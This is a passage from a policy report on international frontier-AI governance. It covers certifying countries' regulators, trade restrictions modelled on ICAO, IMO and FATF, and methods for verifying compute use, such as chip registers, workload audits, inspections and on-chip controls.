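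Fusco would assess the model as people will actually use it, and reassess it after updates or safeguard failures. Evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep secret any details that could help an attacker. Smaller developers and security researchers would have no extra duties unless their work met both conditions. A regulator could also set up this system faster than a full licensing regime, because it would not have to approve every frontier model.

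The proposal deals only with cyber risks, while CIGI's tier two also covers biological weapons and loss of control. It would depend on developers or regulators recognising a serious capability in time, which requires many of the same tests as a licence. If a notice revealed a model that no available safeguard could make safe, the regulator would still need the power to stop its release. An emergency order like the one ARI proposes could provide that power without requiring every developer to ask permission first.

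## Certifying countries and using market access to enforce rules

National licensing does not constrain developers in countries that issue no licences or give one to anybody who asks. CIGI's agency would accredit national licensing bodies, but a government could ignore its verdict with few consequences. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose using trade restrictions to enforce such verdicts. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to judge whether each country's rules for its own developers, and its enforcement of them, meet an agreed minimum. A finding that they do is called jurisdictional certification. Countries that passed would trade AI products and AI chips with one another and refuse to trade them with countries that failed.

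### From minimum standards to trade restrictions

The IAIO would begin by agreeing minimum standards with national regulators, companies and academics. These would address threats to public safety first, as in the CIGI proposal. A country could set stricter rules at home.

Each country would then write the standards into its own law. In one version, governments would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP as a possible threshold for models, a tenth of the EU's figure, and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. Data centre operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models.

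IAIO auditors would examine both the law and the government's ability to enforce it. A country that required safety tests but employed nobody able to judge them should fail. The auditors would not normally inspect AI companies, because an inspector who learned how to train a model with a tenth of the compute could pass the method to a rival country. Leaving inspections to national regulators would keep such secrets within the country, but the auditors would then have to rely heavily on what those regulators told them.

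A small country that cannot afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, while its own courts imposed any penalties.

A country that passed the audit would receive a certificate, and other certified countries would apply two kinds of trade restriction to those without one:

- **Imports.** They would admit an AI product only if every country in its AI supply chain was certified. If a German carmaker used a voice assistant from an uncertified country, it could not sell the car in the certified ones.
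- **Exports.** They would not sell AI chips or advanced models to uncertified countries. A certificate would be necessary for such sales but would not guarantee them, because a government could still refuse to supply a certified rival.

Treaties are often weakly enforced because each member would rather leave it to the others to punish an offender. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to apply the trade restrictions in order to be certified. A country that kept buying from an uncertified one would then risk losing its own access to the group. They admit that governments would find this harder to accept at the start, and that if one important market left, others could follow.

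### Why the proposal leaves out military AI

Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. They give three reasons. First, private companies build most frontier models, and American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want civilian safety to wait for it. They also expect civilian rules to improve military AI indirectly, because armed forces depend on commercial technology.

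Excluding military AI makes the proposal easier to accept, but a government could avoid the audit by moving a project into its defence ministry. The boundary is also unclear, because the paper defines civilian AI by who builds it in one place and by how people use it in another. A commercial model bought by an army would be civilian under the first definition and military under the second.

### Three existing regimes

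The proposal combines features of the international regimes for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering. In all three, an international body sets standards and examines countries, but others apply most of the pressure to comply.

| | Aviation | Shipping | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| International body | ICAO | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
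| Who applies the pressure | Aviation regulators in other countries | Port inspectors | Banks, investors and governments |
| What poor performance can cost | Air routes | Delays and detained ships | Foreign capital |

Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that treaties linked to trade or finance were much more likely to achieve their aims. These links may cause some of that success, but governments may also be more willing to accept them when they already want a treaty to work.

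### Aviation

ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for areas such as pilot licences, aircraft maintenance and airports. Since 1999 it has audited how well governments oversee these areas. A country's score is the percentage of the audit's requirements that it meets. In ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*, which covers almost 100 audit activities, the average score was 68.67%. The average for accident investigation was lower, at 56.05%.

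The world average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Countries had the most trouble fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff, and carrying out inspections. An AI regulator would probably have the same weaknesses, since it would compete with AI companies for experts.

Anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's *USOAP Results* website. The scores measure government oversight, and even a finding of a "significant safety concern" does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe. A careful airline can therefore suffer for its government's failures, and so could a careful AI developer in an uncertified country.

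ICAO cannot ground an airline, so governments enforce its standards themselves. The United States assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, while their American competitors could expand. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The European Union can ban all of a country's airlines, as it did with Indonesia's in 2007. It cleared a few of them in 2009 and the last in 2018.

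ICAO also helps countries with poor audit results. After a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train local staff, and the country resolved it. An AI regime that only threatened poorer countries would do little for those that wanted to comply but lacked the staff.

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried several thousand times as many passengers. ICAO deserves only part of the credit, because engines, navigation and training also improved. Still, aviation auditors can compare their scores with a long record of accidents, which AI auditors would lack.

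### Shipping

The IMO, another UN agency, sets rules on ship safety and pollution. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is responsible for enforcing them. Many owners choose a flag of convenience, a country with low taxes or light rules and little other connection to the ship. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage. Registries earn fees from owners, so a strict registry can lose business to a lax one. Countries could compete for AI developers in the same way, by offering cheap electricity and undemanding licences.

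The IMO has required its members to undergo audits since 2016, but a full cycle takes about seven years. That is tolerable for ships, which last for decades. But an AI regulator audited in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, could have kept its certificate until 2026.

Port inspections are a faster check. Officials board foreign ships, look at their certificates, and examine the equipment and crew more closely if something seems wrong. They can hold a dangerous ship in port until the owner repairs it. Under a regional agreement signed in Paris in 1982, European and Canadian ports share their findings and put the countries where ships are registered on white, grey and black lists, based on how often inspectors detain those countries' ships. Ships from countries with poor records are inspected more often, which gives owners a reason to register in a country with a better one. Flags of convenience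 are not always lax, since Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both been on the white list.

Shipowners also gain little by registering in a country that has rejected a safety treaty, because ports apply the treaty's rules to those ships too. But inspectors can only check ships that enter their ports. Many of the ageing tankers that carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil use obscure or fake registries and avoid strict ports. An AI developer with enough customers elsewhere could similarly do without the certified countries' markets.

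### Money laundering

The G7 countries created FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, the practice of disguising the proceeds of crime. Most of the world's governments have committed to its 40 recommendations, although they are not a treaty. Experts from other countries carry out "mutual evaluations", which include a visit. They grade a country's laws against the recommendations and then its results in 11 areas, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and seize their profits.

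A country with poor grades usually has a year to improve before FATF considers putting it on the grey list. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. The blacklist is for countries that do not cooperate, and FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against them. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea.

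The grey list carries no automatic sanctions. It puts pressure on listed countries largely through banks, which may drop customers there to avoid the cost of extra checks, and through investors who treat the listing as a warning.

### What grey-listing costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tried to measure how much grey-listing reduces capital flows. Countries with weak controls may also have economic problems that drive investors away, so simply comparing listed and unlisted countries would mislead. Kida and Paetzold assembled 2,842 variables that might explain the difference, including credit ratings, growth forecasts and American interest rates. They used a machine-learning method called lasso to select the variables that best predicted capital flows and those that best predicted grey-listing,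 then adjusted for both sets.

The main estimates use quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the grey list. Around the time of listing, capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is about $1.9 billion less a quarter.

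This estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Only about 0.7% of the observations involved grey-listing. The result also ranged from 4.8% to 8.2%, depending on how many quarters around the announcement Kida and Paetzold counted. In their simpler comparison over time, inflows recovered after the first shock, and some of the missing money seemed to have moved into informal channels. The method also cannot adjust for unmeasured causes. If a corruption scandal both led to a listing and scared off investors, the lost investment could be wrongly attributed to the listing.

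Earlier studies disagreed. Kudrle found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, while Morse found that bank inflows fell by about 15% in a later sample. A more recent Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. This estimate relies partly on comparing flows just before and just after each announcement. According to the study, the comparison could miss some of the effect because companies may react while an evaluation is still under way. Grey-listing probably costs countries money, but Kida and Paetzold's main figure is three to six times as high as the newer estimate.

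### Compliance on paper

The threat of listing has changed many laws, but results have lagged behind. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. FATF's own 2022 review found that about half of countries had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only about one in ten achieved good results. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to say whether the effort has reduced laundering.

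The United States shows both the gap and the limits of peer pressure. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave it the lowest grade for its rules on company ownership, but FATF did not put it on the grey list. Congress later required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later, the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

The IAIO would face the same problem. Its auditors could easily confirm that a country had a licensing law. They could check whether the law worked by asking how often the regulator had refused a licence, delayed a release or found a fault that the developer had missed. A regulator with no refusals might be supervising very careful companies or approving everything, and the auditors would need to examine individual decisions to tell which.

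### When the uncertified country is the supplier

Market pressure works best on countries that need access. Mexico's airlines needed American passengers, and grey-listed countries need foreign capital. But in frontier AI, the two leading countries, the United States and China, are the main suppliers. They host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge AI models, compared with 13 from all other countries combined.

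If the United States refused an audit, certified countries would have to give up American models or break their own rules. Giving up the models might hurt their businesses more than the American developers. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, asked what would happen if America cut a country off: "Are your factories going to still run?" The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* quotes him and argues that a state-backed attempt to catch up would be doomed. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion.

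Washington could also threaten to restrict access first. Leicht wrote in *Locked Down* (August 2026) that American officials were considering limiting frontier models to trusted partners. The European Council on Foreign Relations says the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

Other countries do have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a deal in which such countries would keep supplying chips in return for access to frontier models. The United States might break the deal once its AI gave it a large enough lead. Forethought suggests that allies could deter this by demanding a way to disable American data centres, though the US government would be very reluctant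 to agree.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that middle powers (influential countries other than the two superpowers) jointly threaten to switch to open-weight models if the United States restricts access. This threat is credible for ordinary uses, where a slightly older model may be good enough. It is weaker for cyber defence, where a country may need the best model available, and many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

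The IAIO would have far more power if the United States joined. The United States and its allies could then use chip controls to put pressure on almost every country except China. China would have little reason to seek a certificate unless it brought access to better chips, and American politicians are unlikely to offer that. Wiblin thinks there are probably majorities in both parties for tighter chip controls on China (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

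### AI products that cross borders online

Officials can inspect planes and ships when they arrive, but an AI model can reach foreign users without passing any official. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt. The import rule would be especially difficult to enforce for products made with AI's help, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a programmer in an uncertified country used an uncertified model to write a phone app. Officials could ask suppliers for records of the models they used, much as timber companies document where their wood came from, but a dishonest supplier could omit a model from those records.

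Governments can still pressure companies that want paying customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. These changes were easy to make, so the case does not prove that a country of Italy's size could make a company delay a frontier model for safety tests.

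In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the weights of its open models. A trade ban could likewise cost an uncertified country sales and investment without stopping the spread of its open models.

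### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues think restrictions on uncertified AI would generally be compatible with WTO law, though they note that how far that law covers AI is debatable. The WTO's agreements on goods and services let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse for protectionism. Separate exceptions cover essential security interests. As with food, a rule based on an international standard would be easier to defend, and the IAIO could supply that standard.

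A restriction on safety grounds may have to pass a "necessity test". WTO judges weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, and how severely it limits trade. They then ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. A ban on a frontier model from a country with no safety testing would have a good chance of passing, but a ban on that country's translation software would be harder to defend because the importing country could test the software instead. The IAIO could reduce the risk of failing the test by limiting the restrictions to dangerous systems, or by letting a careful company from an uncertified country apply for approval directly.

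Governments would also have to hold their own companies to the same rules as foreign ones. In 2005 WTO judges accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling from Antigua to protect public morals, but found it had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. Similarly, a country that banned a foreign model for lacking a safety test could lose a case if it let a domestic developer skip the test.

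Winning a WTO case might not achieve much. The WTO eventually allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not open its market. Since December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. Countries considering AI restrictions probably have more to fear from tariffs or the loss of AI services than from a WTO judgment.

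### Making companies pass the test

In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers require companies to accept independent audits and pre-deployment testing as a condition of access to their combined markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their commentary for Project Syndicate, lists India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members among the possible participants. LaForge and Orr also want these countries to share testing facilities and incident reports, and to agree on a common agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

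Their proposal avoids a major difficulty with the IAIO by placing the condition on companies rather than countries. An American developer could pass the tests and sell its model in India even if the US government rejected international oversight. But the proposal would require much more technical work, because the coalition would have to test models itself or supervise those who did.

The countries would need to act together. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, including $15 billion from the coalition and $300 million from one of its smaller members. If the tests and audits cost $500 million a year, the developer would lose money by complying for that member alone but would have a strong reason to comply for the whole coalition. However, if testing delayed each release by several months, the developer might launch elsewhere first and leave the coalition's businesses waiting. Meta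 withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty, even though the EU is one of the world's largest markets.

Some people in middle powers doubt that their countries have enough power to try this. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa, where one policy adviser said nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* instead urges safety advocates in these countries to turn from global governance to national interests. According to the forum post *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, Leicht thinks pursuing leverage is unrealistic and wants advocates to focus on making the use of AI go well at home.

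Leicht's objection is strongest if the coalition demands that American companies slow down or stop. Requiring them to test models before selling them would be a smaller demand, and they already do much of this testing. The coalition could begin with tests that take a few weeks and accept results from any qualified laboratory. If the tests found a serious danger, coalition members would still have to be willing to go without a model that their competitors were using. A condition on sales would also not cover models that developers keep for internal use.

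## How compliance could be checked

Countries can punish a government for breaking the rules only if somebody finds out. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers for the United Nations, calls a trusted verification system potentially one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of frontier AI, because major powers increasingly treat the technology as a matter of national security.

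In CIGI's tier one, inspectors would check little beyond whether a system belonged there. In tier two, they would need to verify that developers declared every large training run and that licensed developers met their conditions, such as protecting the model weights. In tier three, they would need to verify that nobody outside the joint laboratory was doing the work reserved for it. Tier four would add a check on the laboratory itself, since it too would be barred from building prohibited systems.

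Inspectors can check a declared activity far more easily than they can rule out a hidden one. They can visit a licensed developer and compare its records with its computers. To enforce tier three, they would have to look for a project without knowing where it was or whether it existed.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA has dealt with both problems for decades. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

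Each state declares its nuclear facilities and the material they hold. Plant operators measure what enters, leaves and remains, and the government reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's records, count and weigh containers, and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

The accounting works like a bank statement. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 541 kg, 9 kg is missing. The cause could be theft or inaccurate measurement.

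The IAEA judges how serious a gap is using the **significant quantity**, the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The missing 9 kg would therefore be serious. But in a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA also needs seals and cameras.

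The IAEA sets detection times according to how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a weapon. It aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year.

An AI agency could define a significant quantity of computing power as the amount needed to train a tier-three model. The agency's detection time would have to be shorter than the training run. This quantity would shrink as algorithms improved, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

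### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they mostly checked the material Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that expands nuclear inspections. A state that accepts it must also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often on 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to test for microscopic traces of nuclear material. About 140 states have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

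Iraq had relied partly on a uranium enrichment method from the 1940s that most analysts considered obsolete. An AI agency that tracked only the newest chips could similarly overlook a large cluster of older ones.

Wider access would also reveal less about AI than about uranium enrichment. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes compute as the part of AI most like uranium, though it warns that the two differ in important ways. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but a chip used to train a prohibited model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and swabbing its surface would not show how it had been used.

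### Belfield's "IAEA for AI"

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency (IAIA) that would develop safety and security standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to AI's benefits. The IAIA would monitor companies and data centres, and might inspect them itself, whereas the IAIO that Trager and colleagues propose would certify countries.

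Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expects the agency to develop gradually. National AI institutes would test models and share their results, and governments would agree on common standards at summits. The agency would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the documents they promised and whether outside testers' findings matched them. Inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not agree on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, 13 years after its founding.

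He would support the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which member states would refuse to export large numbers of advanced AI chips to countries that broke its rules. The supply of these chips would be easier to control than that of nuclear equipment, because many steps in their production depend on one to three companies, while each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

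Critics object that states agreed on the dangers of nuclear weapons but do not agree on those of AI, and that software is intangible. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence of the danger, and that training a frontier model requires a great deal of equipment and electricity. The second reply covers only training, since a thief can copy the finished model. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more compute or if developers became much better at training across separate sites.

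Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could check its members' companies but would have no right to inspect Chinese companies.

### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose a treaty required developers to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that delivered an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a run at the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 2,900 chips for the same time.

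This assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022. It also assumes that the chips never stop and leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments. Chips twice as fast would halve the number needed. The power estimates below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposals for international agreements generally favoured thresholds below 10²⁶ FLOP. The same calculation shows what inspectors would have to find at each level.

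| Threshold in FLOP | Chips for 100 days | Power | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | 2023 US executive order, since revoked |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4.1 megawatts | EU AI Act; proposal by the campaign group PauseAI |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 410 kilowatts | Trager and colleagues |
| 10²³ | 29 | 41 kilowatts | Draft treaty by Tolga Bilge |
| 10²¹ | 1, for only 29 days | 1.4 kilowatts | Draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil |

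Lower thresholds are harder to enforce because the equipment needed to reach them is easier to hide and many more organisations own it. A 41-megawatt site needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites may be able to see. A 4-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre, and 290 chips could fit in one room. At a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for even a single chip in an office.

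Small accounting errors matter more at lower compute thresholds. A register of 10 million chips that was 99.9% accurate could omit 10,000 of them. Those chips could complete three simultaneous secret training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, but would need about 290 days for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A company with 29,000 legal chips could finish a secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days, so an annual inspection would probably miss it. The agency would need continuous records of how companies used their chips.

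Even a perfect count of the compute used to train a model would not show how dangerous the model was. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed dropping compute thresholds from its restrictions on investment in foreign AI. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), the Treasury said that no single measure or threshold was currently enough to distinguish advanced models.

### Keeping track of chips and data centres

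Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording every sale and transfer in a register, from manufacture to destruction. The register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so every company would have a reason to check its buyers.

Auditors could detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a company with 100,000 registered chips had secretly moved 2,900 of them, enough for a 10²⁵ run. If auditors checked 100 chips at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had moved 29,000 chips, auditors would need only about ten checks for the same chance.

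No international register of this kind exists. Manufacturers keep sales records, and developers must notify the EU of models above its threshold. Larger data centres in the EU also report their energy use, but not what they compute. A new register would miss chips sold before it began unless their owners declared them. Belfield thinks this problem would fade because chips become outdated quickly, though older chips would still work.

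A register would also need to record who used the chips, since customers can rent them from another country. Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American computing through data centres in third countries. China's foreign ministry called the rules economic coercion, so Beijing might well suspect that a register run by the United States and its allies was also meant for economic coercion.

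### Checking what the chips compute

Cloud companies already record how much computing power each customer uses, but a rival government would have little reason to trust those records. *If you can't trust then verify*, a technical proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to check them without sending secrets out of the data centre.

The operator keeps a record of its calculations. For each output, it gives the verifier a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the output changes. Thousands of times a day, the verifier chooses an output to audit. The operator sends the original input, the model weights and anything else needed to repeat the calculation to a secure room inside the data centre. Computers belonging to both sides then check whether the calculation was the one the operator claimed.

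If the operator had misreported 1% of its outputs, checking 300 outputs at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported output. But the operator could leave a secret calculation out of the record. The verifier would therefore also need to know how many chips were in the building and whether the declared work accounted for all their time.

Belfield describes a simpler check for unused capacity. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. Researchers would still need to show that such methods work across huge clusters and withstand tampering by a government that owns the building where the chips are kept.

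Inspectors could visit to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield would limit these visits to the largest clusters and let inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks. Inspectors have long visited nuclear and chemical plants, but no international body has the right to inspect AI data centres.

### Checking licence conditions

Chip records cannot show whether a company protects its model weights, reports incidents or restricts dangerous abilities to approved users. To check these practices, the licensing body would need auditors with access to the company's documents, staff and systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous third-party assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

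Scholefield and colleagues propose separate audits of a company's models, information security and management. A network of government AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The researchers note that Britain's AI Security Institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Even the leading governments lack much of the information that such audits would provide. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but no US federal law requires developers to tell the government about incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The article puts the annual budget of the main US testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has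 more power over companies, but many of its best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a secret training run that no inspector has found. In a hypothetical case where 200 people knew about the run, if each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report that year. With only ten people, the chance would be about 10%. In practice, employees would not decide independently, because the same threats or loyalties could keep all of them quiet.

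California and the EU already protect some AI whistleblowers from retaliation. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both houses of the US Congress might support similar protection. An international scheme could add rewards, secure ways to contact the agency, and asylum for people in danger. It would help least in military projects, where an employee who spoke to foreign inspectors could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

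### Controls built into chips

Some proposals would have the chips do part of the monitoring. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another device. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025.

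Other controls would restrict how owners could use their chips. Belfield discusses limiting the speed of connections between chips, which would make it hard to combine them into a large cluster. A chip could also need regular digital permission to keep working, or approval from several parties before a large training run. These last two controls would let an outsider disable important infrastructure, so governments would worry about who held the keys and whether hackers could steal them.

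In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a more drastic change. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations needed for training. The chips could even be designed to run only approved models. However, companies would still own the training chips they had already bought, and inference-only chips might help with the parts of post-training in which a model generates many answers and learns from them.

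| Method | What exists in late 2026 | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of training runs and data centres | EU notices for large models; energy reports | Global coverage |
| Chip accounting | Company sales records; export licences | A shared register that includes older chips |
| Workload records | Cloud companies' usage logs | Research on records that rivals can trust |
| On-site inspection | Nuclear and chemical precedents | Legal access and trials in AI data centres |
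| Protected whistleblowers | Laws in California and the EU | Protection across borders |
| Location checks | Optional software | Proof that they can resist a hostile government |
| Built-in limits on use | Some basic security features | Research, new chip designs and years of replacement |

The Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) had contributors from AI institutes, universities and a nuclear non-proliferation centre. Inspectors would probably combine several methods, but these could fail together, as the safeguards in a safety case can. For example, a state that kept a cluster out of the chip register could also keep it out of the workload records and hide it from inspectors.

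### What inspectors could still miss

**Distributed training.** A developer could split a run among several sites to avoid registration. If data centres had to register once they had 1,000 advanced chips, as Trager and colleagues suggest, a developer would need 29 sites just below the limit for the 10²⁶ run in the example, but only three for the 10²⁵ run. Training across distant sites is slower and harder than training at one, although methods are improving. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers on three continents, using roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶.

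A small team could discover a more efficient training method without a large cluster, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. *Article IX*, a draft treaty provision on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on superintelligence, cites a 2025 estimate by Amazon's David Luan that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Governments could monitor or interview a group that small, but it would grow as knowledge spread, and watching scientists could endanger their privacy and harmless research.

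**Copied weights.** Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original untouched. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a few dozen chips could run it. Inspectors could check security before a theft, but afterwards they could never be sure they had found every copy.

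Governments could move a prohibited project to a military base that inspectors could not enter. Military inspections are possible, since American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty until 2020. But those inspectors counted missiles and warheads, which reveals less than examining an intelligence agency's software. An AI agreement that exempted military sites would need to limit how many chips they could have and include some way to check that limit.

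Fear that inspectors would leak training methods led Trager and colleagues to leave company inspections to national regulators. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The secure room in the LessWrong proposal would reduce this risk, but both countries would have to trust the equipment in it.

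### Verification between the United States and China

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Either might still race if it feared the other was secretly doing so. Suppose a government valued mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1, and holding back alone at 0. It would do better to hold back only if it thought the other side was more than 50% likely to comply. Verification could provide that confidence. But if racing alone were worth 4, the government would always do better to cheat. Inspectors would then have to detect violations early enough for other countries to respond, and the response would have to be severe enough to deter cheating.

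Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), published in the online journal Just Security, argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. The methods described above support this claim most strongly for declared projects and very large training runs, but they offer much less assurance about small secret projects, research and stolen weights.

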